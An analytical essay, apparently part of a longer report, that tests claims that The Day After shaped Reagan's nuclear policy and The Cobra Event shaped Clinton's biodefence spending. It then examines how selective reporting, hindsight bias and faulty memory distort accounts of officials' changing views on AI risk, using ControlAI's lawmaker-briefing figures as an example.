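In his diary on 10 October, Reagan (1983, *Diary Entry*) wrote that he had run the tape at Camp David that morning, and that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He noted that the network had not sold any of its 25 advertising spots and that he could see why. He did not know whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure a nuclear war never happened.

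Reagan wrote the entry on the day he saw the film, when he had no treaty to explain, which makes it the closest thing in this subject to Marta Lind's invented memo. It confirms that the film upset him, but it is evidence against the film having changed his policy. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the film had turned Reagan against his own nuclear policy. If it had, the chance that he would end the entry by defending the deterrent is perhaps 10%; if it had not, perhaps 60%. The entry then lowers the probability from 20% to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but people who quote only the word "depressed" leave out his defense of the deterrent, which is the part that bears on whether his policy changed.

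Reagan's staff saw the film mainly as a problem of public opinion. Kevin Hopkins, a White House aide, watched it on 2 November and wrote to Edwin Meese, one of the president's closest advisers, the next day. His memo, *The Day After* (Hopkins, 1983), called the film "well-done and powerful" and advised the White House to limit any damage or use the film to promote its national security policy. Reagan took a similar view, writing in his diary on 18 November that the film was anti-nuclear propaganda, but that the administration would take it over and present it as a reason to keep going. According to Gizmodo, his two diary entries about the film prove that he thought it vindicated him.

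The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, made a far larger claim in a documentary quoted by JoBlo (2023), saying that the film sent Reagan into "such a tailspin" that he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He also said that the only time Reagan's biographer, who spent three years in the White House, saw the president "flip out" was after Reagan watched the film. Meyer presumably meant Edmund Morris, Reagan's authorised biographer. Morris did not start that work until 1985, so he cannot have seen how Reagan reacted in October 1983.

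In another popular story, Reagan sent Meyer a telegram saying the film had played a part in the treaty. Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a friend's letter. His denial is good evidence because he stood to gain from the story.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, more than four years after the Camp David screening. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The film cannot have given Reagan this idea, because he had proposed almost the same thing on television in November 1981, nearly two years before the screening. He offered then to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own.

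The film also cannot explain why the two sides agreed in 1987 and not earlier. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes the record of a February 1987 conversation in Moscow in which Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet armed forces, doubted that the negotiators in Geneva would make any progress before Reagan left office. The Soviet side was still refusing to settle intermediate missiles separately from long-range weapons and missile defence. Gorbachev dropped that condition at the end of the month, and the treaty followed within the year. The decisive change of position happened in Moscow, where opinions of an American television film hardly mattered.

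### Reagan's turn of 1983–84

A more serious argument for the film's influence concerns Reagan's overall policy towards the Soviet Union. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that the administration reversed this policy in ten weeks. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* gives her start and end dates. On 31 October 1983, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam described the Soviet Union in a speech as the greatest possible threat to the United States. On 16 January 1984, Reagan stressed the two countries' common interests in a television address.

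Fischer attributed the turn to a fear of nuclear war sharpened by the film, a Pentagon briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials had supposedly taken for preparations for a real attack.

The film fits her dates poorly. Reagan had seen it three weeks before Dam's speech, so if it changed his mind, Dam, his deputy secretary of state, did not yet know. The briefing fits better, because Reagan recorded it in *Diary Entry* (1983) on 18 November, in the middle of the ten weeks. His defence secretary and General Vessey gave it in person.

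Able Archer is the most disputed of the three. The exercise, which ran from 7 to 11 November, rehearsed the steps by which NATO would release nuclear weapons. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) traces the idea that it nearly led to war to a single source, Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who was also working for the British. Four books published between 1988 and 1995 carried versions of his recollections, and later authors cited those books and one another. Miles compared the story with files from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whose military intelligence had correctly described Able Archer as a command exercise without troops. The Soviet Politburo spent its first meeting afterwards on domestic business. Soviet units that had raised their alert level returned to normal on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, which would have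 been the worst day to relax if anyone expected an attack.

Other evidence supports the view that the war scare was real. An American intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States "may have" put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger, and the government declassified its report in 2015. After the State Department's historians released more documents, Kaplan (2021) argued in *Apocalypse Averted* that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than even many officials knew. Miles responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that American files can show what Americans believed about Soviet fears, but not what Soviet leaders felt.

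Reagan's own change of view, though, depended on what Americans believed, so he could have been moved by a fear that the Politburo never had. On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. But the passage Miles quotes does not mention Able Archer, and American agencies did not get Gordievsky's reports systematically until after he defected in 1985. Reagan may simply have concluded that the Soviets were afraid from the events of a bad autumn, in which a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

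Election-year politics also explain a good deal. Millions of Americans supported the Freeze, a campaign to stop both sides from building more nuclear weapons. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser in October 1983, recalling that officials had seen the campaign as "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election in '84". McFarlane's memories also form part of Kaplan's case for the war scare, so the same witness supports two rival explanations. Both could be right, since a president might want to sound less frightening to voters and to the Soviet leadership at once.

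All these explanations assume that Reagan's beliefs changed, and the older record makes that doubtful. In April 1982 he said on the radio that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one. Miles points out that the March 1983 speech in which Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" also called for cuts in nuclear arsenals and, one day, "their total elimination". Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* credits *The Day After* with a dramatic effect on Reagan's sense of nuclear danger and notes that he spoke in Tokyo nine days before the broadcast. But the best-known line of the Tokyo speech repeated what he had said on the radio 19 months earlier. In *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), the historian Paul Lettow traces Reagan's dislike of the weapons back to 1945, when he was an actor and planned to speak at a rally against them.

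A Washington Times opinion piece (2018) argued that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's existing anti-nuclear views rather than creating them. The same is probably true of *The Day After*. The change in January 1984 was mostly in his public language towards Moscow, and perhaps in how urgently he felt he needed to talk to its leaders.

### Clinton and The Cobra Event

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in late 1997, is about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Clinton read it that winter. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) quotes his memoirs, in which he says he met the geneticist Craig Venter at a New Year gathering in South Carolina and asked whether terrorists might combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter said it was possible and told him to read Preston's book.

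The plot of *The Cobra Event* involves smallpox combined with another virus. Either Clinton was already worried about that exact combination, in which case the novel did not give him the idea, or he was writing years later and mixed part of the plot into his account of the conversation. TIME's sources may have done something similar when they described Rishi Sunak asking about a statement that came out six days later.

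Nobody disputes what Clinton did next. He asked officials and members of Congress to read the novel, and a senior Pentagon official told him the scenario was "theoretically plausible". On 10 April 1998 he and his cabinet met seven outside experts, and he asked them whether such fears were realistic. The experts later proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years. On 22 May Clinton announced a new policy on terrorism, and in June he asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against biological and chemical attack, including $51 million for a stockpile of medicines.

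The story about the novel became public almost at once. Three weeks before the real announcement, Rall's cartoon *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (1998) showed Clinton finding the book "far more frightening than the memo" and handing out $370 million. By November, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) was questioning whether this was a good way to make policy. Later accounts were firmer about the novel's influence. Time quotes the scholar Martha Crenshaw as writing that Clinton held the April meeting "as a result of having read" the novel. An article reproduced in Slashdot's *Putting Biotech Threats In Context* goes further, attributing a fourfold rise in biodefence funding, to more than $400 million a year, to the meetings that followed.

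The policy had a long history before Clinton opened the book. In a December 1997 article on the danger of a germ attack, Salon (1997) mentioned three years of intense study, millions of dollars in spending and numerous war games since a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Wright, a Pentagon advisory panel recommended another $1 billion for chemical and biological defence in October 1997, and the following month the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington.

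Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, was trying to get more money out of reluctant departments. His boss, Sandy Berger, advised him to frighten the cabinet as thoroughly as he had frightened Berger. In March 1998 Clarke put about 40 senior officials through an exercise in which an incurable hybrid virus spread across California. Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, thought Clinton had made up his mind before the April meeting.

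Some of the experts with whom Clinton checked the novel had helped Preston with it or promoted it. Preston had taken advice from Frank Young, a former health official, and from Richard Danzig, a former Pentagon official who helped him gain access within the government. Young then helped to choose the experts for the April meeting and was one of them, as was Venter, who had recommended the book. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had warned in 1997 that the spending was not based on a sound assessment of the threat, and a deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center thought the focus on germs was drawing money away from defences against more likely attacks. According to Wright, Clinton and his senior advisers seem not to have known about the doubts in Washington's policy circles.

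Clinton gave his own explanation in January 1999, in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). Asked what had got him interested, he cited the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo subway attack, the Oklahoma City bombing and the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes. He mentioned futuristic novels only after these, singling out *The Cobra Event* because Preston's account of his sources seemed credible. He also said Berger had been teasing him that day for having raised the subject six years earlier, when nobody else was thinking about it.

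Clinton probably did think the novel had influenced him, since he brought it up unprompted in front of two reporters who could have made fun of him for it, and a president has good reason to play down a thriller and play up his own foresight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) quotes him as confessing that the thought of a biological attack "keeps me awake at night". The interview transcript shows that he was repeating the phrase back to a reporter who had asked whether any threat kept him awake.

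This is the strongest of the three stories, because the president became interested while the size of the budget was still undecided. Two years of official reports had not led to a cabinet meeting chaired by the president. The novel may well have helped bring one about, and the meeting led to proposals that Clinton adopted. But Clarke wanted that meeting anyway, and the experts would have asked for the money even if Clinton had not read the novel.

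### Which records settled the matter

Some of the most useful papers took decades to appear.

| Record | Made | Public | What it helped to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's diary on *The Day After* | October 1983 | 2007 | The film depressed him; he still wanted a deterrent |
| Hopkins's memo to Meese | November 1983 | Online by 2022 | The White House treated the film as a problem of public opinion |
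| East German and Czechoslovak reports on Able Archer | 1983–84 | After the Cold War | Two of Moscow's allies recognised an exercise |
| Soviet position on the missile talks | February 1987 | Online by 2019 | The remaining obstacle to a treaty was in Moscow |
| Advisory board's report on the war scare | 1990 | 2015 | American officials disagreed about how afraid Moscow had been |
| Clinton's interview | January 1999 | 1999 | The novel was one influence among several |

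Diaries, schedules and lists of films are good evidence of what a president saw and how he felt that day, because he or his staff routinely wrote these things down. Hardly anyone writes down why a policy happened, and an official who does is usually defending it. That is one reason the archives support the scenes in these stories but not the claims that a film or novel changed policy.

But the evidence that most damaged the causal claims was always public. Reagan had made his missile proposal on television in 1981 and called for an end to nuclear weapons in March 1983. In the month Clinton first heard of the novel, Salon described three years of work on germ attacks. A reporter could have found all of this in a newspaper archive the week each story appeared. Anyone who had read CNN in June 2023 could likewise see that work on Biden's order predated the *Mission: Impossible* film.

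## How selective reporting and memory distort these accounts

Newspaper archives can expose a weak story, but only if the story was published. Officials and lawmakers have attended hundreds of briefings on AI risk that no reporter described, and the few that became public are not a representative sample. These accounts also rely on memory, and psychologists have found that people often misremember what they used to think and misjudge why they changed their minds.

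### Who publishes which stories

Advisers promoting a policy have a reason to talk about what persuaded their boss, as Bruce Reed did in the week Biden signed his order. Companies and campaigners want to show that their briefings work, so Dario Amodei told senators that officials found Anthropic's biology tests "disquieting". Opponents look for signs of industry control, and Senator Ted Cruz claimed that AI companies were in effect steering Biden's policy from inside the government. Editors prefer vivid details, so one conditional remark about a Tom Cruise film became "a key factor" in a Fortune headline.

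None of these people gains much by reporting that an official listened politely and didn't change their mind. A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 200 officials each receive a briefing on AI risk.

| After the briefing | Officials | Share of stories published | Stories readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worried | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Less worried | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| No change | 180 | 0% | 0 |

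Readers see six officials become alarmed for every one who becomes less worried, though equal numbers changed their views in each direction. All seven stories are true, so testing each one with process tracing and likelihood ratios would confirm it without correcting the false impression, which comes from the missing stories.

The 180 officials whose views did not change matter more than the lopsided ratio. They make up nine in ten of the officials briefed in this example, but someone who has read seven stories in which a briefing changed an official's mind will probably conclude that briefings are powerful.

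False stories also come from the officials whom the briefing did not move. Suppose that for one in 20 of these 180, an aide or campaigner retells an ordinary meeting as a conversion to alarm. That adds nine false stories to the six true ones, so a story picked at random from the 15 has a 40% chance of being true. That chance falls as the number of unmoved officials grows.

The publication rates depend on who is in power. Under a president who calls fears about AI a hoax, aides have a reason to publicize reassurance and keep quiet about alarm. If the two rates swap, the same 200 officials produce six stories of reassurance for each story of alarm.

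### A campaign that counts its meetings

Published accounts almost never include the officials who were briefed and did not change their views. One exception comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence and asks lawmakers to sign a statement. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) has the usual story of lawmakers who had never heard of the risks and who support the campaign by the end of the meeting. But it also reports that about half of the British lawmakers the group briefs go on to support the campaign.

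García Martínez, the adviser who led the briefings, gives the fuller figures in two posts, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives a later count.

| Period ending | Briefings in Britain | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
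|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | Not given | 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians themselves and 14 with staff only | More than 100 | Not given |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

Dividing 125 supporters by 160 meetings gives 78%. The campaign reports a much lower figure because it excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. A group that wanted only to impress donors could have used 78%, so the choice counts in the campaign's favour.

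The signing rate rose over time. A third of the first 70 lawmakers is about 23 signatures, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78, so roughly 60% of the later lawmakers must have signed, unless some of the early refusers changed their minds. The briefings may have improved. García Martínez also writes that after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and more constituents were writing to their MPs. Supporters probably introduced colleagues they expected to be sympathetic, which would raise the rate even if the briefings were no more persuasive. García Martínez also cites the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development as outside causes.

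An early signature is better evidence of worry than a late one. Staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatories took the risk of signing when few or no colleagues had, whereas the hundredth could point to 99 who already had.

The May 2026 figures still come partly from ControlAI's staff, and lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI employees helped to found. They disclose this and let ControlAI comment on their draft. The lawmakers also chose to attend the briefings. García Martínez at first approached those already interested in AI and only later wrote to the rest, and a politician who thinks the subject is nonsense is unlikely to give it 45 minutes. The 125 signatories are about 8.9% of all parliamentarians in Westminster and the devolved legislatures, and the published rate can't show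 how the others would have responded to a briefing.

Politicians can also sign a statement without having changed their minds. This one opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so signatories are repeating other people's warning, much as Ursula von der Leyen did in 2023. The signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. An MP worried mainly about deepfakes could sign that, as could an opposition peer who wants to remind Labour of its promises. The 48.5% figure covers politicians who had not backed the campaign before their meeting, but some of them may have already agreed with it.

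Little is known about those who did not sign. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite and will rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. Some non-signers may have left more worried but unwilling to say so in public, and others may have left reassured. The posts describe a few people who were unconvinced, though such people seldom appear in accounts of this kind. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. A staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

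Reports of how many lawmakers support a campaign tend to leave out how many were briefed. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, lists its 125 British supporters beside the more than 400 lawmakers it has briefed in four countries, so the two numbers don't show what share of the British lawmakers it briefed became supporters. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed the campaign, the more relevant figure for a news story.

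The signatories' later actions are a better guide to their beliefs than their signatures. Lord Fairfax raised superintelligence in a Lords debate in January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speech shows effort, though some of the wording may be the campaign's. In March, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. In September, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. Asking for a ban that the government opposes commits a politician, especially one from the governing party, to more than the original statement did.

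García Martínez also posted the first article on the forum LessWrong, as leticiagarcia (2025). One reader there concluded that if a small campaign could move lawmakers so easily, lobbyists with better incentives to offer could move them further. Another replied that this would require parliamentarians to behave like ducklings, following whoever reached them first. Surveying the same lawmakers again a year after their briefings would help settle the argument.

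Almost no accounts describe officials becoming less worried about AI risk, and a company that has reassured a minister has little reason to announce it. Using official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 through the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the disclosures do not record what anyone thought afterwards.

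### Remembering what one used to think

Selective reporting affects which stories reach the public, and memory affects what they contain. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; journal version 1975) reports the standard experiment on memory's effect, which studied about 120 students in Israel around Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. Before each trip, the students gave a probability from 0 to 100% for each of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Nobody told them there would be a memory test.

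Between two weeks and six months later, the researchers asked the students to fill in the same form again with the same probabilities they had given before. Students who couldn't remember were to give the probabilities they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

The students' memories of their predictions had shifted towards the outcomes. Among those who waited three to six months, 84% tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to things they believed had happened. After two weeks the share was 67%, and without any bias it would have been about half. For things they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to tell from chance.

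Fischhoff and Beyth fitted two lines through the students' median answers, one for outcomes the students thought had happened and one for outcomes they thought had not. According to these lines, students who had first called an outcome 20% likely remembered calling it about 61% likely if they thought it had happened, and about 20% likely if they thought it had not. Few of the unlikely outcomes did happen, so the 61% rests on limited data, but the two lines stay well apart along their whole length.

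Marta Lind, the invented minister, might once have put the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack at 20%. If one then occurred, she could sincerely tell an interviewer that she had always thought it more likely than not, and her account would leave out her change of view. Bill Clinton may well have worried early about germ weapons, as he said in 1999, but a biased memory would have led him to say the same thing.

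Later research has mostly extended this finding. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) credit the Nixon study and another by Fischhoff with starting research on hindsight bias. Blank and colleagues describe a 1977 follow-up in which people who had just learned a fact remembered being more confident of it beforehand than they had been.

Results from students may not hold for ministers. A chapter on hindsight bias that the CIA (1999) published for its analysts reports a small test on professionals, in which several analysts tried to recall the numbers they had put on past forecasts. The results leaned the same way as those of the student experiments, but the chapter says they were not clear-cut. It also reports that warning people about the bias and telling them to correct for it did not remove it.

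Readers who know how a story ended have the same problem. In another experiment in the CIA chapter, people read 150 words about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. People's beliefs about the result also changed which details they thought relevant. The song about New Jersey and Delaware on Arati Prabhakar's laptop looks like a turning point partly because an executive order followed, and if Biden had done nothing about AI, it would be a funny story about a medal ceremony.

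People remember their past attitudes no more accurately than their past forecasts, and these accounts mostly describe something closer to attitudes. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on a range of social issues, including busing children between districts to integrate schools. Within about two weeks, they put students who agreed about busing into small discussion groups with a well-prepared student, secretly working for the researchers, who argued the other side. Opponents of busing largely reversed their view, and supporters weakened their support or switched sides.

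Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not been through the discussion remembered well. Those who had changed their minds remembered their original opinions as much closer to their new ones, and on average the original supporters recalled having been opponents. Hardly any of them thought the discussion had changed their view. The popular article *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes how people can come to believe they always held their new attitude.

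Gregory Markus (1986) tested memory over nearly a decade, rather than two weeks in a school, using a survey that interviewed 1,669 American high-school seniors and many of their parents in 1965 and returned to them in 1973 and 1982. In 1982 the interviewers asked people to recall their 1973 positions on several political issues. Their recollections matched their 1982 views more closely than what they had said in 1973. The main exception was where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative, which they remembered better, perhaps because people use that label for themselves for years. Officials from 2023 who write memoirs in the early 2030s will be recalling their views after about the same length of time.

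Selective reporting fills the news with officials who changed their minds, while memory tends to make those officials forget that they did. These effects do not cancel out, because advisers and campaigners tell most of the stories about changed minds, and officials themselves are the ones who say they were worried all along. An official's admission of having been wrong is more credible than a claim of long-standing concern, because people tend to forget their earlier views and admitting error is usually against an official's interest. None of the main accounts of Biden, Sunak, Vance or Trump rests on such an admission.

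### Explaining why one changed

An official who correctly remembers changing their view may still be wrong about the cause. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that when people explain themselves, they mostly offer a cause that seems plausible.

In one experiment, researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, yet no shopper named position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. People also name causes that had no effect. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room often thought the noise had lowered their rating of the film, but students who watched it in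 quiet rated it no higher.

The main risk in stories about presidents and films is that people credit a plausible cause that had no effect. People expect a thriller about a rogue AI to frighten a president, so the president, an aide and a stranger could all name it as a cause without any of them having observed its effect. Their agreement would reflect a shared idea of how minds change. Dull causes, such as a year of memos or the mood of a party's donors, are easier to overlook even when they have an effect.

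Other psychologists objected. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that the people in their experiments may have been responding to cues about what the researchers expected. Others criticised the statistics in a related experiment, reanalysed it and concluded that its participants had some insight into their reasons. They thought it more useful to ask when people can report their reasons than whether they can. The review *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn) still attributes much of the difficulty to how the mind works, not only to people's motives, so the strong 1977 claim survives in a weaker form.

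An official's explanation for a change of view is more believable when it is given soon after the event and the cause was large and obvious. The phone calls before Trump's cancelled signing in May 2026 meet both conditions better than most, because they came within a day of the decision. An official who says two years later that one briefing out of fifty changed their mind is mostly guessing.

### When the usual defences work

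Officials' diaries, minutes and messages can correct an account given from memory, but only if somebody consults them. Fischhoff and Beyth also tested students who had never made a forecast and had to reconstruct what they would have said. These students showed about the same bias as those who had written down their forecasts a few months before. A former minister who once kept notes but now speaks from memory is therefore no more reliable than one who kept none.

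The notes also need to contain claims that a reader can check. According to the CIA chapter, the agency's analysts seldom attached numbers to their estimates, which left nothing to compare with their later recollections. Ministers seldom give numbers either. A minister who was "quite concerned" in 2023 and "very concerned" in 2026 might have held the same belief both times but been in a different mood, whereas "I doubt this will happen before 2040" would at least record a specific belief.

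The risk of being contradicted discourages named sources from inventing scenes, at least crude ones. This check works best when people with opposing interests were present and are willing to talk. Several competing accounts of the cancelled order appeared within days, because the winners and losers in the White House both talked to reporters. The check works badly for the film at Camp David, where the main witnesses were the president and a loyal aide. It hardly works for beliefs, since Biden's colleagues could dispute when he saw the film but not how he felt about it.

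Anonymous sources risk even less. Two unnamed witnesses told TIME that Sunak asked in a meeting about a statement that came out six days later, and readers cannot ask them what they meant. People also sometimes keep repeating a story after it has been denied. Nicholas Meyer has denied that Reagan sent him a telegram about the missile treaty, but the story is still repeated.

Several independent accounts offer the best protection against selective reporting and faulty memory. Independent accounts from a reporter, Downing Street and a European critic all place Sunak's shift in the same few weeks of spring 2023. Accounts that share a source, like the books about the 1983 war scare, offer much less protection.

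Even fully independent reporting would not recover the missing 180. Ten reporters working separately would all report on the alarmed officials, because a briefing that changed nothing doesn't make a story. The remedy is to list the meetings in advance and publish every result, as medical journals now expect of clinical trials. ControlAI has come closest to this, mainly with backbenchers and peers. A government could do the same for its ministers by giving them a short questionnaire before each briefing and another a few months later, though few ministers would want their answers on file.
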